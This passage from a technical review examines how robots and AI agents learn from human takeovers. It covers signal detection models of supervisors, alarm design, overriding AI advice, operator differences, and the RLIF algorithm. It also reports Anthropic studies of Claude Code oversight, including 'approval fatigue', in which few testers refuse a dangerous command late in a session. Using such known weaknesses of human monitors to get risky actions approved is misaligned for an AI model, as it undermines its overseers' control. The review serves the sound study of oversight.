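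Treating silence as approval is correct much more often, in about 99 per cent of silent episodes in either column, but partly because failures are rare. When the system fails in 1 per cent of episodes, a learner that assumed every episode went well would be right 99 per cent of the time without any supervisor. Silence lowers the chance of failure from 10 to 1.2 per cent in the first column and only from 1 to 0.4 per cent in the second. The failures that the learner treats as approved are the ones that look most like normal operation, so the supervisor will probably miss them again.

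By contrast, a takeover multiplies the learner's estimated odds of failure by 3.3 in the first column and by 16 in the second. As a system improves, the learner therefore gets more evidence from each takeover and less from each period without one, even if the supervisor's priorities and ability to spot failures stay the same.

A learner could allow for all this given d′ and c, but estimating them requires the rates of hits and false takeovers, and a takeover prevents the outcome that would show whether it was needed. Researchers can get around this by planting failures. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's output on teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of that output. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. They changed their own ratings in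 21 per cent of cases with planted errors and 17 per cent of cases without. Researchers could therefore have learned almost nothing from a log of changed ratings alone about which errors the experts had noticed, and a log of takeovers could have the same weakness.

### Where people put the criterion

In experiments, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots, when one had 100 and the other 85. Sometimes a cue announced that one side was three times as likely to be right, and sometimes that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. Both cues shift the ideal criterion equally, because it depends on the odds multiplied by the ratio of the rewards. Participants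 moved their criteria less than was ideal in every condition, and less for rewards than for odds. If supervisors do the same, they will give too little weight to how often the system fails, and even less to how bad a crash would be.

The shortfall also grows when the evidence is poor. The ideal criterion is then more extreme, because it is the logarithm of the cutoff divided by d′, and d′ is small. But in *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, people with and without autism fell further short of the ideal as the images grew fainter. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* suggests a reason. Its participants kept relying on vague impressions even when these carried almost no information and a simple rule would have worked better. Even with feedback after every trial, they made the most serious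 kind of error at least 25 per cent of the time on average.

A supervisor who moves their threshold for taking over only halfway to the ideal would catch more rare failures than one who reached it. In the worked case with failures at 1 per cent, they would miss 27 per cent of failures instead of 42, but take over from 8 per cent of sound systems instead of 3.6.

The evidence on rare targets fits this, although researchers usually present it as a failing. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when a hundredth did. An ideal observer with the same eyesight, who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad, would have missed about 23 and 53 per cent in the two rarer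 conditions. In airport screening or driving, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so the ideal observer would miss fewer targets. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence to report one (a difference of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The largest shifts came from small studies, which may mean that journals preferred striking results. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there.

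Robot supervisors get feedback mainly when they don't intervene and see the robot succeed. After a takeover, they rarely find out whether it was necessary. If this one-sided feedback has the same effect as ordinary feedback, supervisors should become slower to act as failures become rarer. But Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite pattern when people sort ambiguous items without feedback. As one category becomes rarer, people start to include milder cases in it, so a supervisor might begin to treat small wobbles as failures once the large ones have gone.

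The experiment on robot competency described earlier looks more like this second pattern. The participants' error rates correspond to a d′ of 3.2 for the robot that usually succeeded and 3.3 for the one that usually failed, so people were about equally good at telling failures from successes with both robots. The criteria are about −0.3 and 0.4, respectively, which means people needed less evidence to interrupt the robot that usually succeeded. If the costs are equal, the ideal cutoff would require more evidence for that robot.

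Researchers who know the failure rate could perhaps adjust the supervisors' criterion. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images that might show blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell. When the share of blast images among the reference items rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the labellers missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. Planting extra failures among a robot's runs might likewise lead its supervisors to miss fewer failures and make more false takeovers, but the learner would also train on those false takeovers.

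### Supervisors with an alarm

Many supervisors monitor with the help of a warning system. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to such a system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is holding back on precautions when it is silent. A person can do one without the other, for instance by responding to every alarm but still checking everything when there is none.

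When failures are rare, false alarms are common. Suppose an alarm is correct in 93 per cent of both sound and failing episodes. If 1 per cent of episodes are failing, only 12 per cent of its alarms are correct, but 99.9 per cent of the episodes without an alarm are sound. A sensible supervisor would then rely heavily on the absence of an alarm but comply sparingly when one sounds. People don't separate reliance and compliance so cleanly. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that compliance hardly depended on how trustworthy the absence of an alarm was, whereas false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to a worthless warning indicator throughout the experiment.

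A takeover during an alarm may therefore reflect the alarm more than the robot's behavior, so a learner needs data on whether the alarm was sounding. The same applies when a person doesn't take over while the alarm is silent, because they may be relying on the alarm and not judging the robot's actions at all.

The way engineers set the alarm can also make the pair do worse than it should. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic monitor as two detectors whose errors are partly correlated. They showed that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best setting for the pair. The worked case with failures at 1 per cent shows this if the alarm and the person each have a d′ of 2 and see independent evidence, and the person checks only when the alarm sounds. The alarm alone does best with a criterion of 0.80, but the pair then catches 55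 per cent of failures at an average cost of 0.10 per episode. Lowering the criterion to 0 lets the pair catch 71 per cent at a cost of 0.08, but the alarm then sounds in 17 per cent of episodes instead of 4. Sorkin and Woods stress that the right setting depends on how much work the person already has.

An engineer may instead have to choose between a human and an automatic monitor. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a rule that compares their expected values, given their miss and false-alarm rates, the failure rate and the value of each outcome. Suppose the human misses 8 per cent of failures and takes over in 27 per cent of episodes without a failure, as in the first worked case, and the automatic monitor misses 15 per cent and takes over in 10 per cent. If the outcomes are valued as in that case, the human is the better choice only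 if the system fails in more than about 11 per cent of episodes. The comparison holds the human's rates fixed, although a human who knows that failures are rarer should change them.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how much people gain from such help. In three experiments with 113 participants in all, people judged whether an image made of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. The split was only 52 to 48 per cent. On some trials they had advice from an automatic aid that was right 93 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3. If two detectors see independent evidence, the best way of combining them gives

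d′ = √(d′_person² + d′_aid²).

The participants had a d′ of about 2 by themselves, so the best combination of their judgments and the aid's would have reached about 3.6. With the aid, they reached about 2.5. They would have done better by ignoring the images and always following the aid.

Participants' criteria moved towards the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. Showing how strong the aid's evidence was did not help. Overall performance came closest to that of someone who follows the aid on 93 per cent of trials and otherwise relies on their own judgement, but the criteria did not fit that strategy either. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reported similar shortfalls. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal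 detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85 and 96 per cent reliability improved people's discrimination, but one with 60 per cent did not.

For a learner, that shortfall means many more false takeovers. If 10 per cent of systems fail and the costs are those used above, an ideal supervisor with a d′ of 3.6 would take over from 6 per cent of the systems that were working properly, while one with a d′ of 2.5 would take over from 18 per cent.

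### Overriding AI advice

Rejecting an AI system's advice resembles a takeover in that a person replaces the machine's decision with their own. It is easier to study because researchers know whether the advice was correct. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched in only 34 per cent of cases where the AI was right and kept their own answer in 80 per cent of cases where it was wrong.

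Those two rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 for telling good advice from bad, with a clear bias towards rejecting it. The AI was right in most disagreements, so about 57 per cent of the overrides rejected correct advice. People were often competent at the task but judged the advice badly. Berger and colleagues got better results by having a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, decide whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. This beat giving people the advice by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Perhaps a learner could use takeovers in a similar way, by asking a second person to judge a recording of the moments before each one.

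A system's design can also shift the criterion without visibly affecting accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, in some conditions with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw its recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the AI also explained itself. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but were just as prone to the shift. If robot displays have similar effects, upgrading the display could change how often people take over even though the robot and its supervisors are the same, and a learner might attribute the change to the robot.

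A machine that reports its uncertainty could improve the supervisor's sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI whose confidence is more informative than with a more accurate one that is as confident when wrong as when right. This result is a calculation about an assisted decision-maker. Bartlett and McCarley's participants ignored the strength of the aid's evidence, so people may not benefit in practice.

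### Continuous control and degrees of failure

The strongest objection to applying the theory to robots is that continuous control does not divide naturally into episodes. If a supervisor makes 36 false takeovers during an hour of sound driving, the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent when each second counts as an opportunity and 0.1 per cent when each tenth of a second does. The shorter interval raises the supervisor's d′ by about 0.8 although their behaviour is the same. Researchers can avoid this by treating each whole task, such as inserting one peg, as an episode, but they then have to ignore when in the task the person acted.

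Evidence also builds up as the supervisor watches. In sequential sampling models, which include the decision field theory behind Gao and Lee's model of trust, the supervisor adds up evidence over time and acts when the total reaches a boundary. If each second of watching separates failing from sound systems with a d′ of 0.5, sixteen independent seconds give a d′ of 0.5 × √16 = 2, so the supervisor in the worked case could be someone who watches for 16 seconds and then decides once. Suppose instead that the supervisor can act at any second, starts from a failure rate of 1 per cent and takes over when the chance of failure reaches 1 in 21. They would then need at least 13 seconds on average to take over from a failing system. If the episode went on long enough, they would catch every failure, but would also take over from up to a fifth of the sound systems.

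In this model, many misses are takeovers that came too late, and their number depends on how much time the task allows. The timing of a takeover is therefore also evidence, since an early one suggests an obvious fault or a low boundary. To tell which, a learner needs a model of what the person could see at each moment, which is much more information than d′ and c provide.

Classifying events as either sound or failing is also too crude for many tasks. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) lets an event belong to both categories by degrees. Each event has a degree of failure s between 0 and 1, and each response has a strength r, so a light touch on the wheel can count for less than a full takeover. The smaller of s and r counts as a hit. Any excess of r over s counts as a false alarm, and any excess of s over r counts as a miss.

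In the corridor, s could be the value gap. A supervisor who stays silent at 4 and 3 cells and takes over completely at 2 scores a hit of 0.20 out of a possible 0.30 (0.02 + 0.08 + 0.20), a hit rate of 67 per cent. The takeover also counts as 0.80 of a false alarm out of a possible 2.70, or 30 per cent. Under the two-category version, the score would depend on where the researcher drew the line between sound and failing. The fuzzy version replaces that line with a scale, but someone still has to choose the scale, and the supervisor may not see a value gap of 0.20 as one-fifth of a failure.

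Even a supervisor who detects a failure may not know what to do about it. In 1976, according to a review by MITRE, an American research organisation, Curry and Gai divided the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. Signal detection theory covers only the first step. An operator who is sure that something is wrong, but not what, may hold back while they work it out, and the log will show no action, just as it would if they had noticed nothing.

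## Differences between operators and within one operator over time

Each model so far describes one supervisor whose habits stay the same. Logs from laboratories and car fleets usually record takeovers by many people over weeks or months, but most learning methods treat all the takeovers in a log as one person's.

Any part of a model can vary from person to person. Among the corridor's supervisors, Ann tolerates more loss than Dina, Ben sees less clearly, Carla finds taking over more burdensome, and Eli has a lower opinion of the cart. Two people who take over at the same cell may also correct the cart differently, because one steers better or because they prefer different routes.

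### How much people differ

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same four recordings of a robot exploring simulated tunnels, so the robot's behavior could not explain any differences between them. In each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck or missed an unexplored passage, and each person could intervene once by placing a waypoint for it to drive to. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the 5 with the most. Experienced operators said they gave the robot time to recover on its own.

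Expertise explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in takeover timing, going by the sums of squares in the analysis, and differences between tunnels explain about 30 per cent. Most of the rest must come from differences between people in the same group and from each person's inconsistency, which the analysis did not separate. The analysis also appears to have treated all 108 takeovers as independent, although each person made four, so the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests.

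Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint. The robot explored more after help from experienced or intermediate operators than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group (6.8) and well above the intermediate group (4.2). Only 19 people answered that question, but their answers suggest that a learning system can't weight corrections by operators' confidence.

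Driving studies show similar variation. In *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, Ma and Zhang put 32 people in a simulated car that could handle every situation itself, so no takeover was necessary. A questionnaire had classified half of them as aggressive drivers and half as defensive, and each person's car drove in one of the two styles. The table gives the average number of takeovers per person.

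| | Aggressive car | Defensive car |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive drivers | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Defensive drivers | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Defensive drivers took over three times as often from the aggressive car as from the defensive one, while aggressive drivers, if anything, took over more often from the defensive car. The averages over all drivers obscure this difference because they are fairly similar for the two cars, at 2.5 and 1.9 takeovers. Among drivers who took over as the aggressive car approached a junction, defensive drivers did so earlier, 6.8 seconds before the stop line on average, compared with 4.4 seconds for aggressive drivers.

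People within a group also differed widely. If everyone in a group had the same takeover rate and each takeover were independent of the last, the variance of the counts would roughly equal their mean. In these four groups, the variance was two to four times the mean. One aggressive driver in the defensive car took over nine times on straight road alone, out of about 22 takeovers by that group of eight.

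*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 17 people commuted on real roads for a week with a system that controlled speed but not steering. The drivers recorded a spoken reason after each intervention, which could be as small as a change to the set speed. They intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, most often because the car was working as designed but they wanted something else, such as a higher speed through a bend. Drivers also differed considerably from one another. If one driver presses the accelerator in a bend and another brakes there, a model with a single reward function won't fit both.

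Reaction times vary even more. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The two-second window in Sirius suited its one operator but would be too short to include the start of the mistake for many of these drivers.

Drivers' behaviour after a takeover may be easier to pool across individuals than their decisions to take over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and fitted one braking model to some of them. For drivers not included in the fitting, the model predicted the distance to the car ahead over the next five seconds with a median error of 1.34 metres, given that car's recorded motion. Comparing it with models fitted to each driver would show how much accuracy is lost by pooling.

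### Fitting one supervisor to two kinds of people

Suppose 100 people each supervise one run of the corridor cart, which always goes straight. Half have a threshold of 0.05 and half have a threshold of 0.5, and nobody makes random errors. An analyst who assumes that they all aim for the same distance, with some random error, would estimate the average distance and its standard deviation, as McPherson and colleagues do for a single person. These are 2 cells and 1 cell.

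| Cells from the drop | Takeovers | Share of arriving carts taken over | Takeovers predicted by the fitted supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0 | 0% | 7 |
| 3 | 50 | 50% | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 38 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 24 |
| Too late | 0 | – | 7 |

The fitted model predicts that supervisors take over most often at 2 cells and let seven carts go over the edge. No actual supervisor took over at 2 cells or let a cart go over. If engineers made the cart turn at 2 cells to suit the model, the cautious half of the supervisors would still take over every time.

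Fitting a separate takeover rate to each cell avoids the bell curve but creates another error. The cautious half of the supervisors took over before the cart reached 2 cells, so only tolerant supervisors saw it there. As a result, going straight appears in the third column to bother people at 3 cells but not at 2. A learner that counts the absence of a takeover as approval would estimate that going straight is more acceptable at 2 cells than at 3, and a larger log with the same mix of people would only make that wrong estimate more certain.

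### What it costs to tell people apart

Fitting a threshold to each person removes the error if each person provides enough takeovers. If one person's takeovers scatter by one cell around their usual distance, the average of 4 takeovers is uncertain by half a cell and the average of 16 by a quarter. McPherson and colleagues got 40 points per person by asking people to mark where they would step in. Schwager's drivers averaged almost 200 interventions in a week, although these were spread across bends, junctions, roundabouts and traffic. A robot that seldom fails might need months to produce as many. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) models average takeover times, but notes that collisions depend on the individual driver's time, and that predicting this would require data on that driver.

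A hierarchical model needs less from each person because it assumes that their thresholds come from a common distribution. With bell curves throughout, the estimate of someone's usual takeover distance is

w × (their own average) + (1 − w) × (everybody's average), with w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

Here n is the number of takeovers by this person, σ is the scatter of one person's takeovers and τ is the scatter of usual distances between people. Suppose the average across everyone is 2 cells and σ and τ are both 1. The estimate for someone who takes over once, at 3 cells, is 2.5, and after nine takeovers at 3 cells it is 2.9. The data must include repeated takeovers by the same people, or σ and τ can't be separated. They must also cover a fair number of people, since an estimate of τ from five experts would be very unreliable. The bell curve is wrong for the pool of 100 above, so the model starts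 every newcomer at 2 cells, but this error shrinks as their takeovers accumulate.

A mixture model assumes a few types of supervisor and is used to estimate which type each person is. In that pool, one takeover can be enough to identify a person's type. Under the noisy gate of Luo and colleagues, a takeover at 3 cells raises the probability that the person is cautious from 50 to 95 per cent. But the analyst has to choose the number of types, and people may not fall into types at all. Ma and Zhang's two groups are distinct partly because the study excluded moderate drivers, who made up 30 per cent of those screened.

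Differences in correction skill call for another method. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each person's skill along with the policy. Their method, ILEED, needs to know who gave each demonstration but not who is good at the task. It assumes that person i chooses actions in state s by

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|,

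where π* is the best policy, |A| is the number of available actions, and ρ_i(s) is the person's skill in that state, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). Training looks for the policy and the skills that together make the recorded actions most likely, so the actions of erratic people count for less.

Skill and policy can be hard to separate. Suppose that at 3 cells Ivan turns 95 per cent of the time and Jo turns 60 per cent of the time, and that both otherwise go straight. These rates fit a best policy that always turns, with skills of 0.9 for Ivan and 0.2 for Jo, but they also fit a best policy that turns 95 per cent of the time, with skills of 1 and 0.22. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can find the right policy if it knows which skills each state requires and the states share enough of them, because a person's skill in one state then limits their possible skill in others.

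ILEED was tested on demonstrations by six people who used a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Its success rate averaged 66 per cent over seven mixtures of the data, against 62 per cent for behaviour cloning without skill estimates. The gain was 7 to 8 percentage points when the data came from two people in the same skill group and 3 to 4 points with two groups, but there was no gain with all six people. This is odd for a method meant to exploit differences in skill, and some of the gain may have another source.

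For takeovers, the skill estimate applies only to the corrections. A tolerant supervisor who takes over at 1 cell and always turns perfectly would get a high rating, even if 1 cell is a bad place to take over. Rating each person's corrections and thresholds separately would address this problem but require more data. The model also treats every departure from the best policy as random, so it may rate someone as unskilled for consistently grasping an object from the less popular side. In the Q-OIL recordings, the share of corrections that improved on the robot's action varied between participants, which suggests that people do differ in how well they correct.

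### Learning how to supervise

The same person's reasons for intervening can also change over time. In Schwager and colleagues' preliminary tests, people new to the driving system were more cautious with it, and had to get used to it before they began correcting behaviour they merely disliked. A driver's interventions may therefore reflect fears early in a log and preferences later, even if the fears and preferences themselves haven't changed.

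The largest dataset on experience comes from programming. Anthropic found that people who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But interruptions rose with experience too, from 5 per cent of the agent's turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users.

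Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users would therefore look harder to please if a model counted only interruptions, and more trusting if it counted only approvals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who didn't give up, and they may have supervised differently from the start.

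### Getting tired of checking

Fatigue within a session is different from experience over months. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many actions stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

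Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Still, the drop is large, and signal detection theory predicts that people lean towards approving when dangers are rare.

The hit rate alone doesn't show whether tired testers stopped noticing harmful commands or just became more willing to approve commands. If they refused 3 per cent of harmless commands both early and late in the session, their sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.9 to 0.2. If that refusal rate dropped from 3 to 0.5 per cent, their sensitivity stayed at 0.9 and only their criterion moved. A learner could correct for a criterion shift by adjusting the criterion over the session, but if sensitivity fell, the later refusals contain little information to learn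 from.

A person's threshold also depends on the type of request. Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of its requests to run a single action but 39 per cent of its proposed plans. A learning algorithm that estimated their standards from the single-action requests would predict that they accept almost every plan.

### When takeovers become rarer

A falling takeover rate, which robotics papers often present as a sign that the robot is learning, can also mean that the supervisor has become laxer. Suppose the corridor cart turns by itself at 4 cells in 60 runs out of 100 and would wait until 2 cells in the other 40, and the supervisor takes over at 3 cells in all 40. The next month there are only 20 takeovers in 100 runs. The cart may now turn at 4 cells in 80 runs, or it may be unchanged and the supervisor may be letting half of the late turns go ahead. The expected number of crashes per 100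 runs falls from 0.8 to 0.4 if the cart has improved, but rises to 2.4 if the supervisor has become laxer, because turns at 2 cells fail 10 per cent of the time.

The number of takeovers alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the full log does, because only the second case contains 20 runs in which the cart went past 3 cells without a takeover. Even the full log can't show whether the supervisor stopped paying attention or had learned that the cart usually turns at 2 cells and decided to wait.

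An independent measure of the machine's performance helps explain changes in how often people intervene. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Improvement in the agent is therefore the more likely explanation for the drop, although the success rate covers only the hardest tasks and the intervention figures cover all sessions.

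Jiang and colleagues used recordings to compare people, but a laboratory could also use them to track changes in one supervisor. It could show the supervisor similar recordings every few weeks and note when they step in. If they step in later on the same kind of failure, the supervisor has changed, regardless of any changes to the robot. This takes some of the supervisor's time but puts no robot at risk. Because the supervisor knows this, they may wait longer to step in than they would with a real robot.

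## What an agent learns when it is trained to avoid takeovers

RLIF, an algorithm by Luo and colleagues, trains a robot to reduce takeovers, although a falling takeover rate is ambiguous evidence that the robot has improved. The learner receives −1 for the step before each takeover, 0 for every other step, and no reward for the task itself. It stores its own steps and the supervisor's in one dataset, trains a policy on them by reinforcement learning, collects more supervised runs and repeats. The supervisor's corrections show where other actions lead, but the algorithm does not make the learner copy them. The learner can therefore outperform a clumsy supervisor if the supervisor takes over at the right moments.

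### A limit on the lost reward

Luo and colleagues prove that

V* − V_learned ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

V* is the expected total reward of the best possible policy, and V_learned is that of a policy that avoids takeovers as well as any policy can. V_ref is the expected total reward of the reference policy, which the supervisor uses as the standard for judging the machine, and V_exp is that of the supervisor's own policy. δ is the threshold for a takeover. ε is the share of steps at which the learned policy acts differently from the reference policy or from the supervisor, whichever share is larger.

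With δ at 0.05, ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the last term is 0.05 × 0.1/0.01 = 0.5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no policy can earn more than 100 in total. If the reference policy falls 2 short of the best policy and the supervisor falls 6 short, the learned policy falls at most 2.5 short. The corresponding bound for DAgger, which compares the learned policy only with the supervisor's, is 6.5.

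The proof assumes that the supervisor follows the rule with probability β, and so leaves the machine alone with probability β when the value gap is within δ and with probability 1 − β when it isn't. As long as β is above 0.5, a policy gets the fewest takeovers by keeping every gap within δ. It then loses at most δ per step compared with the reference policy, and only at the steps where it acts differently. Adding up the discounted losses gives δε/(1 − γ). The same argument applies to the supervisor's own policy, and the bound is the smaller of the two totals.

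The theorem assumes that the gate has no memory, that training finds an exact optimum, and that the supervisor would never have reason to interrupt the reference policy or their own policy. The last assumption limits how weak the supervisor can be. In the proof, the gate opens if the machine's action is worse than the reference policy's by more than δ. A supervisor whose own actions always pass this test can fall short of the reference policy by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 5 out of 100 in the example. The theorem therefore covers supervisors who are slightly worse than the reference policy but not those who score a tenth of what it scores, although RLIF's advantage over imitation is largest with weak supervisors.

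In the experiments, the gate uses the reference policy's values to compare the machine's action with the supervisor's own. Every supervisor passes that test, but the guarantee relative to the reference policy no longer holds. The corridor supervisor whose turns succeed half as often as listed in the table takes over only at 1 cell. If the cart turns by itself at 1 cell, this supervisor never has a reason to take over, and the cart succeeds 70 per cent of the time. With the gate from the proof and δ at 0.05, the cart would have to turn by 3 cells and would succeed at least 98 per cent of the time.

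Luo and colleagues use a small example to show that the bound can't be made tighter in general. The machine faces the same choice at every step, between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. Suppose the reference policy picks the good action 90 per cent of the time and the supervisor 80 per cent, with δ still at 0.05. A machine that picks it 85 per cent of the time is just within the threshold. It earns 85 out of 100, so its shortfall of 15 is the reference policy's shortfall of 10 plus δ/(1 − γ) = 5. This is exactly the bound, because ε is 1 when the only state is one where the policies differ. (The published proof adds δ to the reference policy's rate at this step, but the worst case requires subtracting it.)

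A machine that picks the good action 85% of the time and one that picks it every time are both within the threshold. They get the same takeover reward, so training does not reward the first machine for improving.

### RLIF with simulated supervisors

Luo and colleagues first tested RLIF in a 6 × 6 grid, where they could compute values exactly, and it found the best route from start to goal from takeovers alone. They then tested it on a robot hand that turns a pen and on two simulated walking robots. The pen scores below are success rates, and the walking scores are on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The imitation column gives the best of four versions of DAgger and HG-DAgger in each row.

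| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | Best imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 43 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

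The imitation methods perform much worse as the supervisor gets worse, while RLIF's performance on the walker and hopper hardly changes. With the strongest walker supervisor, one version of HG-DAgger did slightly better than RLIF, so learning from the timing of takeovers adds little when the corrections are excellent.

Making takeovers random tests how much of the result comes from their timing. With the weakest walker supervisor, random takeovers cut the score from 103 to 19. But the hopper still reached 104 with random takeovers and a supervisor who scored 40. This may be because random penalties fall only on the machine's own actions, not on the demonstrations, and so push the policy towards the demonstrated behaviour. Each run started with expert demonstrations (50 for the pen and the hopper, 10 for the walker), and copying them scored 54, 44 and 65 on the three tasks. The learner whose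 supervisor scored 15 therefore had much better examples than that supervisor could give.

The reference value function matters more than the supervisor's skill. The drop from 103 to 34 mentioned earlier was for the walker with the weakest supervisor, after Luo and colleagues trained the function on data from a policy that scored 10 instead of one that scored 110. A score of 34 is better than the supervisor's but no better than copying the starting recordings. With a reference of intermediate quality, the walker reached 66.8. Even with the strongest supervisor, the poor reference lowered the score from 109.0 to 78.9, with large differences between runs. RLIF can therefore work with bad corrections, but it depends on good judgement about when to make them.

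### All the policies that avoid takeovers

In the example with two actions, every policy that picks the good action at least 85 per cent of the time avoids takeovers equally well. Pronovost and colleagues describe such sets of tied policies in general. They represent a policy by its visits, the discounted share of time the machine spends in each state taking each action. If all randomized policies are allowed, the achievable visits form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners.

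In the corridor, a run that starts at 4 cells can end in five ways, with a turn at 4, 3, 2 or 1 cells or with a fall. A policy amounts to the shares of runs that end in each way, which add up to 1. The polytope of these shares therefore has five corners, and at each corner every run ends in the same way. The success rate is a weighted sum of the shares: 1.00 times the share of turns at 4 cells, plus 0.98 times the share at 3, and so on.

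The expected number of takeovers is also a weighted sum of visits. On a polytope, a weighted sum is lowest along a face, which may be a corner, an edge or something larger. Training a policy to avoid takeovers confines it to that face but does not favor any point on the face over another.

When δ is 0.05 and the supervisor makes no mistakes, the face in the corridor is the edge between turning at 4 cells and turning at 3, and its policies succeed 98 to 100 per cent of the time. When δ is 0.15, the face is a triangle that also includes turning at 2, and its worst policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time. When δ is 0.5, only falls are excluded, and the worst policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a gate is by the difference in success rate between the best and worst policies on the face. A supervisor who interrupts every action that differs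 from the best one shrinks the face to a single point, while one who objects only to one action in one state leaves nearly all policies on it.

Some actions are off the face because they make a later takeover unavoidable, even though they never trigger one directly. For example, going straight at 4 cells would be off the face if the supervisor took over at 3 cells whatever the cart did there.

### What RLIF picks

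RLIF still has to select one of these policies. Its underlying algorithm adds a small reward for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's actions are, to keep the learner exploring. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the weight on entropy shrinks to zero, the result is the same as removing every action that is not on the face and then training on a reward of zero. Only the entropy reward then distinguishes the remaining policies, so the learner picks the most random policy that avoids takeovers.

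In the corridor, the cart therefore ends its runs in each permitted way equally often. With δ at 0.5, it turns at 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells in a quarter of runs each and succeeds 89.5 per cent of the time. It succeeds more often with a stricter supervisor, but only because that supervisor rules out the worse options.

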